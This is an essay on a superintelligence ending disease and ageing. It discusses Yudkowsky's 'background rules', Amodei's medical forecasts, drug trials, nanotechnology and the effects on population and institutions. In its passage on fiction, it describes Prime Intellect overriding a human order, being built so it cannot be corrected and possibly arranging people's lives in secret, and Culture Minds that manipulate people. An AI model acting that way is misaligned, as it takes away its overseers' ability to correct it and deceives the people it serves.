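The eradication of smallpox is probably the best historical example of changing only a background rule. While the vaccination campaign ran, it protected only the people it reached and those around them. The last natural case was in 1977, and countries then stopped vaccinating. A child born today needs to do nothing to avoid smallpox and may never hear of it. A disease that had shaped human life for thousands of years disappeared, and people went on working and raising children as before. But smallpox was one disease among many, so its eradication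 can't show what would happen if all diseases disappeared.

Whether an end to ageing would change only the background rules depends on how it worked. A single change that everyone received and passed on to their children would be as impersonal as gravity. But if the same effect required a yearly injection from one supplier, that supplier could raise the price or turn someone away, so people would have to stay on good terms with it for as long as they wanted to live.

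An equal income for everyone resembles the flat gift of a million dollars, while a benefit that shrinks as people earn more resembles the top-up. The equal income passes most of the tests, but a parliament can change the amount, and people who want more will lobby for it much as they might pray to a god. Yudkowsky's definition also excludes legal regulations, though the income could still be a good policy.

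The rescuing AI is harder to classify. It deals with people one at a time, but a background rule can do that too, just as gravity acts on each falling apple separately. If an AI caught everyone who fell more than three metres, people would soon regard long falls as harmless and builders would stop putting up railings. That would be a background rule, though a strange one. It would stop being one if the AI began deciding whom to catch based on whether they had been reckless or might learn something from a broken leg. People would then have a reason to plead with it or pretend to be more careful than they were.

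### Are the rules people want too complicated?

Another commenter on *Free to Optimize* doubted that improved rules could be as simple as gravity. The things people care about are complicated at the level of atoms, so a rule that protected them might need an intelligence to apply it. People would then still live in a world controlled by an alien mind, even if a friendly one. The commenter thought it might be better for such a system to seem like a person, because people are good at reasoning about other people.

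A rule against stabbing is difficult to define because it would have to permit surgery, and so distinguish a surgeon from a murderer with the same knife. Even "no disease" is unclear, since it might or might not cover grief, or deafness in someone who is content to be deaf.

Yudkowsky replied that rules should be judged by how easily people can predict their effects, not by how complicated they are in absolute terms. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, take up a few lines, but most people couldn't use them to predict anything. A complete description of how a judge thinks would be vastly longer, yet people can often guess what a judge will decide because their own minds work in much the same way. He admitted that a world with meddling gods would be less predictable even in this sense, because the gods would be cleverer than people.

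His answer works for the surgeon and the murderer, since nearly everyone would classify them the same way. It works less well for deafness, because people disagree about how to classify it and would have to guess which side the AI would take. It also assumes that the AI uses human concepts. So the scenario is most convincing for changes that need little interpretation, such as removing the malaria parasite, and less convincing for preventing all suffering, which would require the AI to constantly decide what counts as harm.

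### Prime Intellect and the Culture

A rule can also be short without being simple in the way that matters, as in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002. Its hero, Lawrence, builds computers that follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless this would break the First.

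A reporter asks one of the early machines what it would do if Lawrence were drowning half a mile from shore and a convicted murderer were drowning a quarter of a mile out. The machine says it would save the murderer because it would be more likely to succeed, but that in real life it would also have to consider whether the murderer might kill again. It promises always to reach the same conclusion in the same situation, but neither swimmer could predict that conclusion without knowing everything the machine knew.

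Its successor, Prime Intellect, refuses to let Lawrence go back on stage after a gunman opens fire in a television studio, even when he threatens to make it an order. Lawrence is annoyed but rather pleased. Then the machine gains the power to remake the universe, and the same law obliges it to protect everyone from all harm. Caroline, who had been on her deathbed, becomes immortal in a paradise where she can have anything she wants, but she doesn't feel that her life has meaning.

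The First Law is closer to the $250 gift than to a background rule like gravity. Although it applies to everyone, never changes and fits in one sentence, it requires the machine to make a separate judgment about each person at each moment, based on what it expects to happen to them.

In an essay about the novel, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams blames part of the disaster on Lawrence, who built a machine that wouldn't let him correct it. But he also doubts that power over sickness and death makes people happy. He had spent time in casinos with card counters who won or lost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. They could barely hide their boredom, because they knew they would come out ahead in the long run. Winning the first million had been an adventure, but by the second it was a grind. This supports Yudkowsky's point that people need their efforts to matter. It is weaker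 evidence against ending disease alone, since a healthy person can still fail at almost anything.

At the end of the novel, Lawrence and Caroline are alone in an empty world, apparently mortal again, and another day of life becomes worth working for. Williams suggests that Prime Intellect may have staged this because it had worked out what they needed. If so, they are living under what look like impersonal laws of nature while an AI secretly arranges everything. People in Yudkowsky's scenario might also be unable to tell whether their superintelligence had faded away.

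In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky raises a different objection to a much more pleasant world, the society called the Culture in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. The Culture has no poverty, and its humanlike citizens live in perfect health for about 400 years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its great ships and habitats. Some of the Minds manipulate people, but Yudkowsky says he would object to them even if they didn't. Anyone who wants something can ask a Mind, which provides it. The citizens play very complicated games, but nothing lasting depends on who wins.

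Yudkowsky compares the Culture's Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children supposedly help to save Narnia, but Aslan could have led the armies without them, and he is the one who defeats the witch. Yudkowsky asks whether readers would prefer to have the Culture's health, wealth and freedom without Minds taking over the leading role. He would, and he suggests either keeping superintelligences away from ordinary people or creating people whose emotions let them live happily alongside them.

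Prime Intellect fails because it won't leave anyone alone. The Culture's Minds could make human effort feel pointless even without interfering, because people could always ask them for help. To avoid this, a superintelligence would have to end ageing and then refuse to help with someone's physics homework or failing business. Yudkowsky's picture therefore depends on the superintelligence fading away, but many people would resent that part most, since someone whose business was about to fail might not see why the AI should stop at medicine.

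One commenter on the essay doubts that people could keep the leading role for long, even if existing people grew more intelligent at a gradual rate that was good for them, as Yudkowsky wanted. Among six billion people, the commenter argues, somebody would want to grow as fast as possible and would soon overshadow everyone else as a Mind does. The superintelligence would need a rule about how fast anyone could improve to prevent that. Another commenter thinks that people need the Minds to protect them from those who would seize power. Either way, something would have to enforce the rules after the superintelligence had vanished.

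### In what sense would the change be gradual?

People could describe any of three scenarios as gradual, though they would be very different to live through. A superintelligence might introduce a new rule in stages even though it could do so at once. It might change the rule overnight, with effects that take decades to appear. Or it might have the power to change almost everything and rarely use it.

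Introducing changes in stages would give people time to adapt, but if the change is a cure, people would die waiting for it. More than 50 million people a year die of disease and old age. If an AI could prevent all these deaths at once but instead reduced them evenly to zero over ten years, over 250 million people would die in the meantime. A slow pace is easier to defend for changes to the human mind. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to give civilisation "emergency first aid", but he advised humanity to take things slowly afterwards.

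A sudden change in the rule could still have slow effects. Suppose everyone's body stopped ageing tonight but didn't become younger. A 30-year-old would feel the same tomorrow and might see no clear difference in the mirror for ten years. Children would keep growing up, and it would take 60 years for anyone to reach 90 with the body of a 30-year-old. Plans would change much sooner, and pension funds would have to rethink their promises within days of hearing the news.

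Gradual change is most misleading when an AI has power it isn't using. Imagine one AI that cures a major disease every five years because it can't work any faster, and another that keeps the same pace by choice. Death rates would fall equally fast in both cases. With the first AI, people could use that trend to make a reasonable guess about the next five years. But the second AI's ability would have jumped long ago, so the trend would reflect only what it had chosen to do so far.

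## How fast could disease and ageing be ended?

An AI can delay a cure only if it could have delivered it sooner, and nobody knows how quickly even a superintelligence could end disease or ageing. Curing diseases one at a time would lengthen life much less than most people expect. Stopping ageing would lengthen it enormously, but proving that a treatment works could take decades.

### Why curing one disease adds only a few years

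Someone who survives cancer at 75 may die of a stroke at 78. Statisticians call this competing risks. The National Center for Health Statistics calculated from US life tables for 1989–91 that ending all cancer would add about three years to life expectancy at birth, and that ending all major diseases of the heart and blood vessels would add almost seven.

The gains are small because an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. If cancer accounts for a fifth of the risk at every age, curing it gives everyone the risk that people 2.6 years younger face now. In general, cures that leave a fraction f of the risk at every age add about 8 × log₂(1/f) years:

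| Share of the risk that cures remove at every age | Years of life gained |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 53 |

Even in the last row, life expectancy in a rich country would rise only from about 80 to about 133, because the remaining 1% of the risk would keep doubling.

Slowing ageing would change how fast the risk of death doubles. An average 30-year-old in a rich country can expect about 50 more years. Halving the speed of ageing from age 30, so that the risk doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, would raise that to about 85 more years. This is a larger gain than the same person would get from removing 90% of the risk at every age.

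If ageing stopped completely, the risk would stay constant. Suppose it were 1 in 1,000 per year. Each year a person would have a 99.9% chance of surviving to face exactly the same prospects again, so the mean remaining life, m, satisfies

$$m = 1 + 0.999m$$

which gives 1,000 years. The deaths would be spread very unevenly. About a tenth of people would die within 105 years and half within 693, while another tenth would live for more than 2,300.

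Accidents, suicide and homicide kill roughly 1 in 1,000 Americans each year, although some of those accidents are falls by frail old people. At that rate, a town of 10,000 people who never aged would still have about ten deaths a year. In practice, ending death would mean ending ageing and disease while people still died in accidents. To prevent those deaths too, a superintelligence would have to make the world much safer or rescue people one by one, and individual rescue is hard to reconcile with changing only the background rules.

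### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* forecasts how fast AI could transform medicine. Amodei runs Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience. His forecast starts when "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

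Amodei doesn't think this would transform the world in days. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and he asks what would similarly limit progress once intelligence was plentiful. In biology, cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months. Thousands of processes in the body affect one another, which makes good data scarce and makes it hard to change one process predictably. Clinical trials add years, partly because of regulation. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits, for example by inventing cell experiments that replace tests on animals.

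Amodei still expects biology to speed up at least tenfold. He thinks more than half of all progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or equipment. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

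The history of CRISPR only partly supports him. Biologists first had to work out what the repeated sequences in bacterial DNA were for. The crucial clue was that pieces of them matched viral DNA, which biologists could see only after other researchers had sequenced enough viruses. Even a cleverer biologist would therefore have spent some of the 25 years waiting for data.

Amodei thinks even 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years might be possible, but he is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose each treatment needs five rounds of animal tests, one after another, and each round lasts six months. A million AI biologists could develop thousands of treatments at once, but none would be ready in less than two and a half years.

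By the end of this compressed century, he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, to reduce cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and to prevent Alzheimer's disease. He also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years. Medicine would have to slow ageing to achieve that, because adding 75 years through cures alone would mean cutting the risk of death at every age to about 1/660 of its present level.

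Amodei calls this doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. But he acknowledges that most of that rise came from preventing early deaths, particularly in childhood, a gain medicine can't repeat. His better evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He thinks a lifespan of 150 might give many people time to reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to their remaining life expectancy every year.

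Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar forecast on *60 Minutes* in April 2025. He said AI might help cure all disease within about a decade and could cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Amodei's forecast is a little more cautious, since he expects some rare cancers to persist and doubts that medicine could easily reverse existing damage from Alzheimer's. But if powerful AI had arrived in 2026, the earliest date he considered, his 5 to 10 years would end between 2031 and 2036, close to Hassabis's date.

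Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who has written about the drug industry for more than 20 years, has often criticised this sort of optimism. He argues that the main problem is failure in clinical trials, rather than the design of molecules. Most drugs that enter trials fail, usually because they don't work in people or because they harm them, so designing drugs faster may just bring the same failures sooner.

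### What AI-designed drugs have achieved

Trials of AI-designed drugs are beginning to test Lowe's argument. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that as of October the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. These three are among the most advanced:

| Drug | Condition | What AI did | Stage in November 2026 | Next step |
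|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase 3 | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 | Results in about October 2029 |

A phase 1 trial tests safety in up to about 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs that a drug works in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with the alternatives in as many as 3,000. According to FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI cites, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% of those get through phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remainder get through phase 3. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 6%.

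So far AI seems to have helped most at the start of clinical trials. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1 but may not keep that advantage later. If AI raised the phase 1 success rate from 70% to 90% and changed nothing else, overall success would rise only from about 6% to about 8%. Doubling the phase 2 rate instead would raise overall success to about 13%. To do that, AI would have to get better at predicting what works in patients, which is the problem Lowe emphasises. In one early failure, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified using AI never got beyond an early trial.

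Rentosertib is the best test of AI's own contribution. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on a placebo. That is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. The phase 3 trial will treat about 320 patients for a year each, and it should take about three years from the first dose to the main results. A superintelligence might recruit the patients faster, but each patient would still need a year of treatment.

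Zasocitinib has the strongest results, although it is debatable whether AI designed it. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by combining physics-based simulations with machine learning, and the company's research chief rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two large trials, 61% and 52% of patients on zasocitinib had improved by at least 90% on a standard psoriasis scale after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that the drug completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for a rival drug that targets the same protein.

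These results support one of Amodei's main replies to critics, that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A trial distinguishing a 55% recovery rate from a 50% one needs about 1,560 patients in each group. If the rates are 61% and 5%, it needs fewer than ten per group. Amodei cites the covid vaccines, which were approved in nine months, and thinks future drugs could go through the whole process in about a year.

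But even an excellent drug needs a large safety trial. A company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that harms 1 patient in 1,000. It could treat them all at once, but some harms take years to appear. Covid vaccines were unusually quick to test because the virus was spreading so fast that many people in the placebo groups soon caught it.

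None of these drugs is a direct test of Amodei's forecast. The forecast starts from the arrival of powerful AI, a term *The Adolescence of Technology* defines as he did before, whereas Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. But zasocitinib does show how slow the present system is even when a drug works well. It took about six years to go from discovery to FDA review. At that pace, a perfect drug that an AI designed today would reach the FDA in about 2032.

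### Why a drug against ageing is slow to prove

An ageing drug would be harder to test than any of these, because its main benefit builds up slowly. Suppose researchers recruit 65-year-olds, of whom 8% would normally die within five years, and give half of them a drug that slows ageing. The table shows roughly how many people they would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in deaths:

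| What the drug does | Five-year trial | Twenty-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Slows ageing by a tenth | 370,000 | 2,800 |
| Slows ageing by half | 16,000 | 140 |
| Stops ageing | 4,300 | 45 |

After five years, people taking the weakest drug would be only six months younger biologically than everyone else, so nearly as many of them would have died. To detect this small difference, researchers could wait 20 years or run one of the largest drug trials in history, but neither is a quick way to choose between a hundred candidate drugs.

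Amodei thinks the most important thing may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, such as a blood test that shows within months whether a drug is working. It would have to stay accurate once people were trying to improve their scores. Grey hair is a fair sign of age, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. Blood tests could mislead in the same way, and the obvious way to check one is to wait and see whether people whose scores improved live longer. Researchers might have to do that only once, but it could take decades. Short-lived animals such as mice, which live only two or three years, give faster answers, but what works in mice often fails in people.

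Reversing ageing would be much easier to demonstrate than slowing it. If a treatment gave 65-year-olds the bodies of 25-year-olds, their risk of dying would fall by a factor of about 32, and a five-year trial with 100 people in each group would probably detect the difference. Doctors would see patients' eyesight, muscles and kidneys recover long before the trial ended, so they would hardly need to count deaths. A superintelligence that wanted to end ageing quickly would therefore have good reason to try to reverse it rather than slow it.

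### The nanotechnology shortcut

The most ambitious idea for repairing the body is molecular nanotechnology, which would use machines smaller than a cell to fix damage molecule by molecule. In 1998, Bostrom thought that people who had nanotechnology but no superintelligence would need several years to learn to design complicated machines and medical instruments. He expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly. It could presumably do the design work much faster than people, too.

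Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a route to nanotechnology through proteins. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into particular shapes, which largely determine what they do. Many already work as tiny machines in living cells. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could predict how a chain would fold could design proteins that acted as the first nanomachines. An AI could then order the matching DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into protein. He wrote that the ability to "crack the protein folding problem" would be enough to achieve nanotechnology in the time those laboratories took to fill the orders.

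Yudkowsky cites designs for molecular factories that would copy themselves in less than an hour. If they doubled every hour, one gram would become about 8,600 tonnes in 33 hours, enough to give every person on Earth a gram. On this account, a superintelligence might be able to repair everyone's body within weeks of deciding to, without building any ordinary factories.

### What AlphaFold did and didn't prove

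People have since solved much of the protein-folding problem. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists now use these predictions routinely. Six years after AlphaFold 2, nobody has used them to build molecular nanotechnology, although the laboratories that Yudkowsky described are faster and cheaper than they were in 2001.

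Taken literally, then, Yudkowsky's claim was wrong. One reply is that predicting the shape of a natural protein is a different task from designing a machine. AlphaFold can predict how a given chain will fold, but not which chains would make a useful assembler or how thousands of parts should work together. He imagined a superhuman mind that would use its knowledge of folding to work all of that out.

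The reply is reasonable, but it makes the original claim much less informative. If cracking protein folding includes being able to design every part of a working nanomachine, it is unsurprising that this would be enough to produce nanotechnology. The prediction was interesting because it treated folding as the main obstacle, and AlphaFold suggests that at least one other large obstacle remains.

Prediction may have been the wrong problem to focus on. Drexler (1981), in *Protein design as a pathway to molecular manufacturing*, argued that designing a protein to fold in a chosen way is much easier than predicting how natural ones fold, because a designer can pick chains that fold reliably. Biologists have since designed new proteins, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing so. Those successes haven't led to a general-purpose assembler either, but no superhuman designer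 has tried to build one.

A materials scientist raised a more basic doubt in *For FAI*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong. The author didn't believe that lack of intelligence was the only thing stopping people from making an assembler out of a few bottles of chemicals. Moving individual atoms means breaking strong bonds, and the quantum equations for the process get rapidly harder to solve as the number of particles grows. The author compared the task to building a chosen Lego model by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded.

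Several commenters answered that every living cell is already a self-copying molecular machine. One of them, a biologist, thought cells showed both the promise and the limits of the idea, since they build almost everything from a few dozen standard parts, make frequent mistakes, and spend a lot of energy on repairs. The biologist expected artificial versions to have similar constraints. Another commenter replied that the same reasoning about birds would have ruled out jet aircraft. But jets depend on fuel and factories that birds don't have, and the biologist pointed out that artificial molecular machines might need equivalents.

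### Would nanomachines work inside the body?

The best-known physical objections to the machines Drexler later proposed come from the physicist Richard Jones. Drexler imagined rigid parts such as gears and rods, shrunk to the size of molecules. Jones (2008), in *Coming soon (or not)*, argues that such designs are wrong for a warm, wet environment like the human body. In water at body temperature, molecules constantly collide with small parts and make them shake and bend. Surfaces also stick together much more strongly at that scale than in ordinary machines.

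Cooling the machines would help less than one might expect, because thermal vibrations shrink only in proportion to the square root of absolute temperature. Cooling from body temperature to that of liquid nitrogen, about −196 °C, only halves them. Liquid helium, at about −269 °C, would reduce them to roughly one-ninth, but Jones says that industrial processes that need such low temperatures or an extremely good vacuum are very painful and expensive.

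The writer Michael Anissimov replied to Jones that a cold, airless factory outside the patient could build heat-tolerant robots about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which would then be sent into the body. He thought such factories would pay for themselves even if they needed liquid helium, because they could mass-produce things like solar cells with almost no human labour. Jones answered that he had never assumed the factory would be in the body. He said that the proposals still relied on the same mechanical principles for the finished robots to move, sense their surroundings and process information there.

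Another commenter suggested avoiding the problem by passing blood through tiny filters outside the body and then returning it, much as dialysis does. That might remove harmful cells or molecules, but it couldn't directly repair neurons in the brain.

Jones expects medical nanomachines to develop gradually from today's drug-delivery particles, with steering, sensors and simple computing added over time, and to work more like living cells than like clockwork. A superintelligence might develop them much faster. Jones's objections are strongest against one kind of machine, and a superintelligence far better than us at chemistry could choose another. It might use proteins and modified cells, which already function in the body.

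Living machines can also multiply fast. The bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes, and with unlimited food the descendants of a single cell would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. In practice, they run out of food first. Food would also limit a superintelligence using similar machines, but it would need only a few thousand tonnes of them to treat everyone and could grow them in tanks, as drug companies already do with modified cells.

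Even then, a superintelligence would have to work out what the machines should repair. Researchers disagree about how much of ageing comes from damage to DNA, from proteins that clump together, from cells that stop dividing, and from other causes. If existing data can't settle this, a superintelligence would have to run experiments on living tissue and wait for the results. It would also have to learn which changes are safe. Removing too many old cells might damage the heart or brain, and helping cells divide might cause cancer years later.

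A superintelligence that was certain of its methods could skip the trials and treat everyone at once. Amodei assumes that an AI that shared human values wouldn't break the law to save time, so it would have to persuade people to let it go faster. Regulators would have to decide how far to trust its predictions. They might well ask for at least one long trial, during which people would keep dying of disease and old age.

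## Would ending death leave the rest of life as it was?

If the trials succeed and disease and old age stop killing people, the change might affect more than medicine, because most people plan their lives expecting to die by about 90. The closest precedent is the fall in child mortality, because frequent child deaths were also a background rule until about two centuries ago.

### What changed when children stopped dying

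In most societies through history, about half of all children died before age 15. In Sweden, whose records go back to 1749, 40% did in the three decades after 1750. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) puts the worldwide figure at one in four in 1950 and about 4% now.

In 1800 the average woman had five to seven children and probably saw two or three of them die in their first few years, according to Our World in Data's *How child mortality has declined in the last two centuries* (2018). By 1950 fewer than 1 in 20 children in the richest countries died before age five, and women there had two or three children. In China, the share of children who died fell from one in three in 1950 to one in a hundred in 2015. The change isn't complete, since 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, according to UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026).

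All this happened too gradually for most parents to notice a break, but it transformed family life. About 14 years pass between a woman's first pregnancy and her last child's first birthday if she has six children two and a half years apart, but only about four if she has two. Smaller families gave women more time for paid work and let parents keep each child at school for longer. In 1820 about one adult in eight could read, compared with almost nine in ten today.

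Falling child deaths didn't cause all of this by themselves. Women who have been to school tend to have fewer children, and those children are more likely to survive, so cause and effect run in both directions. France's birth rate was already falling in the early nineteenth century, when about 44% of French children still died. But small families could hardly have become normal everywhere while half of all children died, because couples needed an average of four births to raise two adults.

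Death rates also fell before birth rates did, which made the population grow. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. The world had about one billion people in 1800 and has 8.3 billion now. A mother from 1800 would recognise bedtime in a modern home, but she might be astonished that the mother there had two children, a degree and a job. Changing one background rule therefore changed much of what depended on it, over several generations.

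### How many people would there be?

The most obvious worry about ending death is overpopulation. In 2026 the world has 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths for every thousand people, according to the United Nations estimates in INED's *All countries*. At that rate the population would double in 84 years. If deaths fell to 1 per thousand, roughly the rate for accidents and violence used earlier, it would double in about 47 years. The population grew faster than that in the late 1960s, at about 2% a year.

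The world had about 132 million births and 63 million deaths in 2025 (Statistics Times, 2025). Almost ending death would raise the yearly population increase from about 69 million to about 124 million. The percentage growth rate would then fall, because more and more of the population would be past the age of having children.

In the long run, the number of children each woman has matters most. Imagine 1,000 young adults, half of them women, who settle on an island where nobody ever dies. This is how many people would live there:

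| Children per woman | After 4 new generations | After 10 new generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2,773 | 3,267 | 3,333 |
| 1.6 | 3,362 | 4,571 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 11,000 | None |
| 2.5 | 8,207 | 42,566 | None |

If each woman has F children and F is below 2, each generation is smaller than the one before, and the total population can never exceed 1,000/(1 − F/2). If F is exactly 2, the island gains 1,000 people per generation. Growth is exponential only if F is above 2.

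This largely explains a surprising projection by the demographers Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010). In *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging*, they found that Sweden's population would grow only from 9.1 million to 11.0 million over a century if nobody aged after 60. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, they explain that explosive growth is impossible when women have fewer than two children on average.

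Assuming that treatment stops ageing but doesn't reverse it also keeps the number down. People who stop ageing at 60 still have a 60-year-old's risk of dying. If that risk is 0.6% a year, about 45% of them will die within a century. A treatment that made them biologically 25 again would save many more.

Migration can affect a single country's population more than ageing does. Statistics Sweden's *The future population of Sweden 2025-2070* projects that, with everyone ageing as usual, the country will pass 11 million people in 2041 and reach 11.8 million in 2070, in large part because of immigration. But the world can't gain or lose people through migration, and women worldwide still have 2.2 children on average, so Sweden is a poor guide to the global total.

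*Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence* (Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues, 2015) modelled the world's population on the assumption that treatments would nearly eliminate disease over 20 years and also let women stay fertile. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence*, which quotes the study at length, gives the study's main projection as 14.8 billion people in 2100. Different assumptions about births gave between 11.6 and 20 billion. The United Nations (2024), which assumes ordinary ageing, expects about 10.2 billion.

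An extra 4.6 billion people would be a serious problem with today's technology. The study found that it might become nearly impossible to reduce the share of undernourished people, and that carbon dioxide in the air would pass 600 parts per million. But it assumed no breakthrough in food production, and a superintelligence that could end ageing could probably improve farming and energy too.

Births might also fall. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that when fewer children died of malaria, births fell by more than deaths, so population growth slowed, although critics had feared overpopulation. The essay infers that longer lives would probably reduce the burden on the planet too.

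That inference seems weak. Parents who expect their children to survive don't need to have extra ones, but keeping a 90-year-old alive gives nobody a similar reason to have fewer. If women stayed fertile, some might raise a second family at 100, but women might also wait longer to have children because they would have no biological deadline. If every woman had two children but the average age at birth rose from 30 to 60, the island would gain people half as fast.

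If births stayed too high, the philosopher John Harris would rather limit reproduction than lifespans. The public may partly agree. In a survey of 198 Britons described in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, 69% preferred a world of 2 million people living to 100 over one with 64 million living to 75. Their preference for longer lives over more people began to weaken at around 150 years. But a legal limit on children would be an immediate and huge intrusion into couples' ordinary lives.

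Some countries have the opposite problem, a shrinking population. Bulgaria had 6.9 million people in 2021, and the United Nations expects it to have 5.5 million in 2050. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* calculates that the 2050 figure would be 5.9 million if women immediately had enough children to replace their generation, and 6.3 million if Bulgarians had Japan's death rates. In countries like this, longer lives would counter population decline before they caused overpopulation.

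### Pensions, fortunes, jobs and rulers

Even with a stable population, most institutions would have to change. Hughes and colleagues explored scenarios in which the average retirement age rose to 114 by 2100, yet public pensions grew from 6% of economic output to about 14%. By comparison, Sweden is raising the age for its guaranteed pension from 66 to 67 by 2030. If Sweden kept adding a year every five years, the age would reach only 81 by 2100.

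Retired people would at least cost less to look after. Population Europe reports that Swedes in their nineties consume about twice as much as the average person, and that almost all the increase at older ages is health care. People who never became frail wouldn't need most of that care, and they could go back to work.

For an individual, saving for an endless retirement could be easier than it sounds. Someone who wants $20,000 a year and earns 3% on savings after inflation needs about $298,000 to retire for 20 years, and about $667,000 to live on the interest forever. A worker who saves $10,000 a year would reach the first sum in 22 years and the second in 37. But not everyone could do this at once, because somebody has to make the things that retired people buy. If all that saving lowered the interest rate to 1%, the same worker would have to save for 110 years to retire permanently.

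Compound interest would also make inheritance matter less and existing wealth matter more. At 3%, $100,000 grows to about $37 million in 200 years. Someone who invested the same amount a century later would always have about a nineteenth as much. Heirs now divide large fortunes when the owners die, and governments can tax the estates. If owners stopped dying, a country that wanted to limit the concentration of wealth would have to tax living owners' wealth.

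Senior jobs would rarely open up. If a firm has 100 senior managers who each stay for 25 years, it has four openings a year. If they left only when an accident killed them, it would have one opening a decade. There is some evidence that this would slow new ideas. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that when star life scientists died unexpectedly, researchers who hadn't worked with them published about 8% more in the stars' fields. A university whose staff didn't age could get some of the same benefit by making senior posts temporary, but the people holding them would have to agree.

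Prison sentences would become harder to set. A 30-year sentence takes more than half of a 30-year-old's remaining life now, but would take only 3% of a 1,000-year life. A life sentence would become far harsher than the judge intended, and nearly 200,000 people in the United States are serving one. Legislators could replace life sentences with fixed terms, but they would have to decide how long a murderer with centuries to live should spend in prison.

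Rulers may be the most worrying case. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years until he died in 1975, and the country held free elections less than two years later. A dictator with a 3% chance each year of dying naturally and a 3% chance of losing power in some other way would rule for about 17 years on average, or about 33 if he couldn't die naturally. Democracies that limit terms in office would change little, except in posts held for life, such as seats on the US Supreme Court.

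Some of these effects would begin as soon as people heard the news, while others would take decades:

| | Soon after the news | After decades |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions | Funds find that they have promised to pay people for centuries | Retirement becomes a long break between careers |
| Inheritance | Heirs give up plans that relied on a parent's house | The oldest owners hold more and more of the wealth |
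| Careers | Few people notice anything | Younger workers wait for vacancies that rarely come |
| Life sentences | Prisoners appeal against terms that now have no natural end | Prisons hold people whose victims' grandchildren have forgotten the crime |
| Dictators | Rivals who were waiting for a natural death consider a coup | The dictators who survive have ruled for longer than any before them |

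Child mortality fell over generations, so institutions had time to adapt. If a superintelligence ended ageing in a single year, they would have almost no time to do so.

### What if only some people stopped ageing?

All of this assumes that everyone gets the treatment. Hughes and colleagues estimated that even the wealthiest countries couldn't provide it widely at an initial price of $10,000 for each added year of healthy life. At $5,000, rich countries could manage, and they would eventually save more on treating disease than they had spent. Poor countries would struggle even with a 95% discount on that lower price, because the remaining $250 a year would be a quarter of the average income in a country where it is $1,000.

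Commenters on the study objected that the price would probably fall long before 2100. A superintelligence might also make the treatment so cheap that cost hardly mattered. But child mortality suggests that a low price may not be enough for a treatment to reach everyone. Many of the methods that save children are cheap and have existed for decades, yet 15% of children in Niger still die before age 15, about 50 times the rate in the safest countries.

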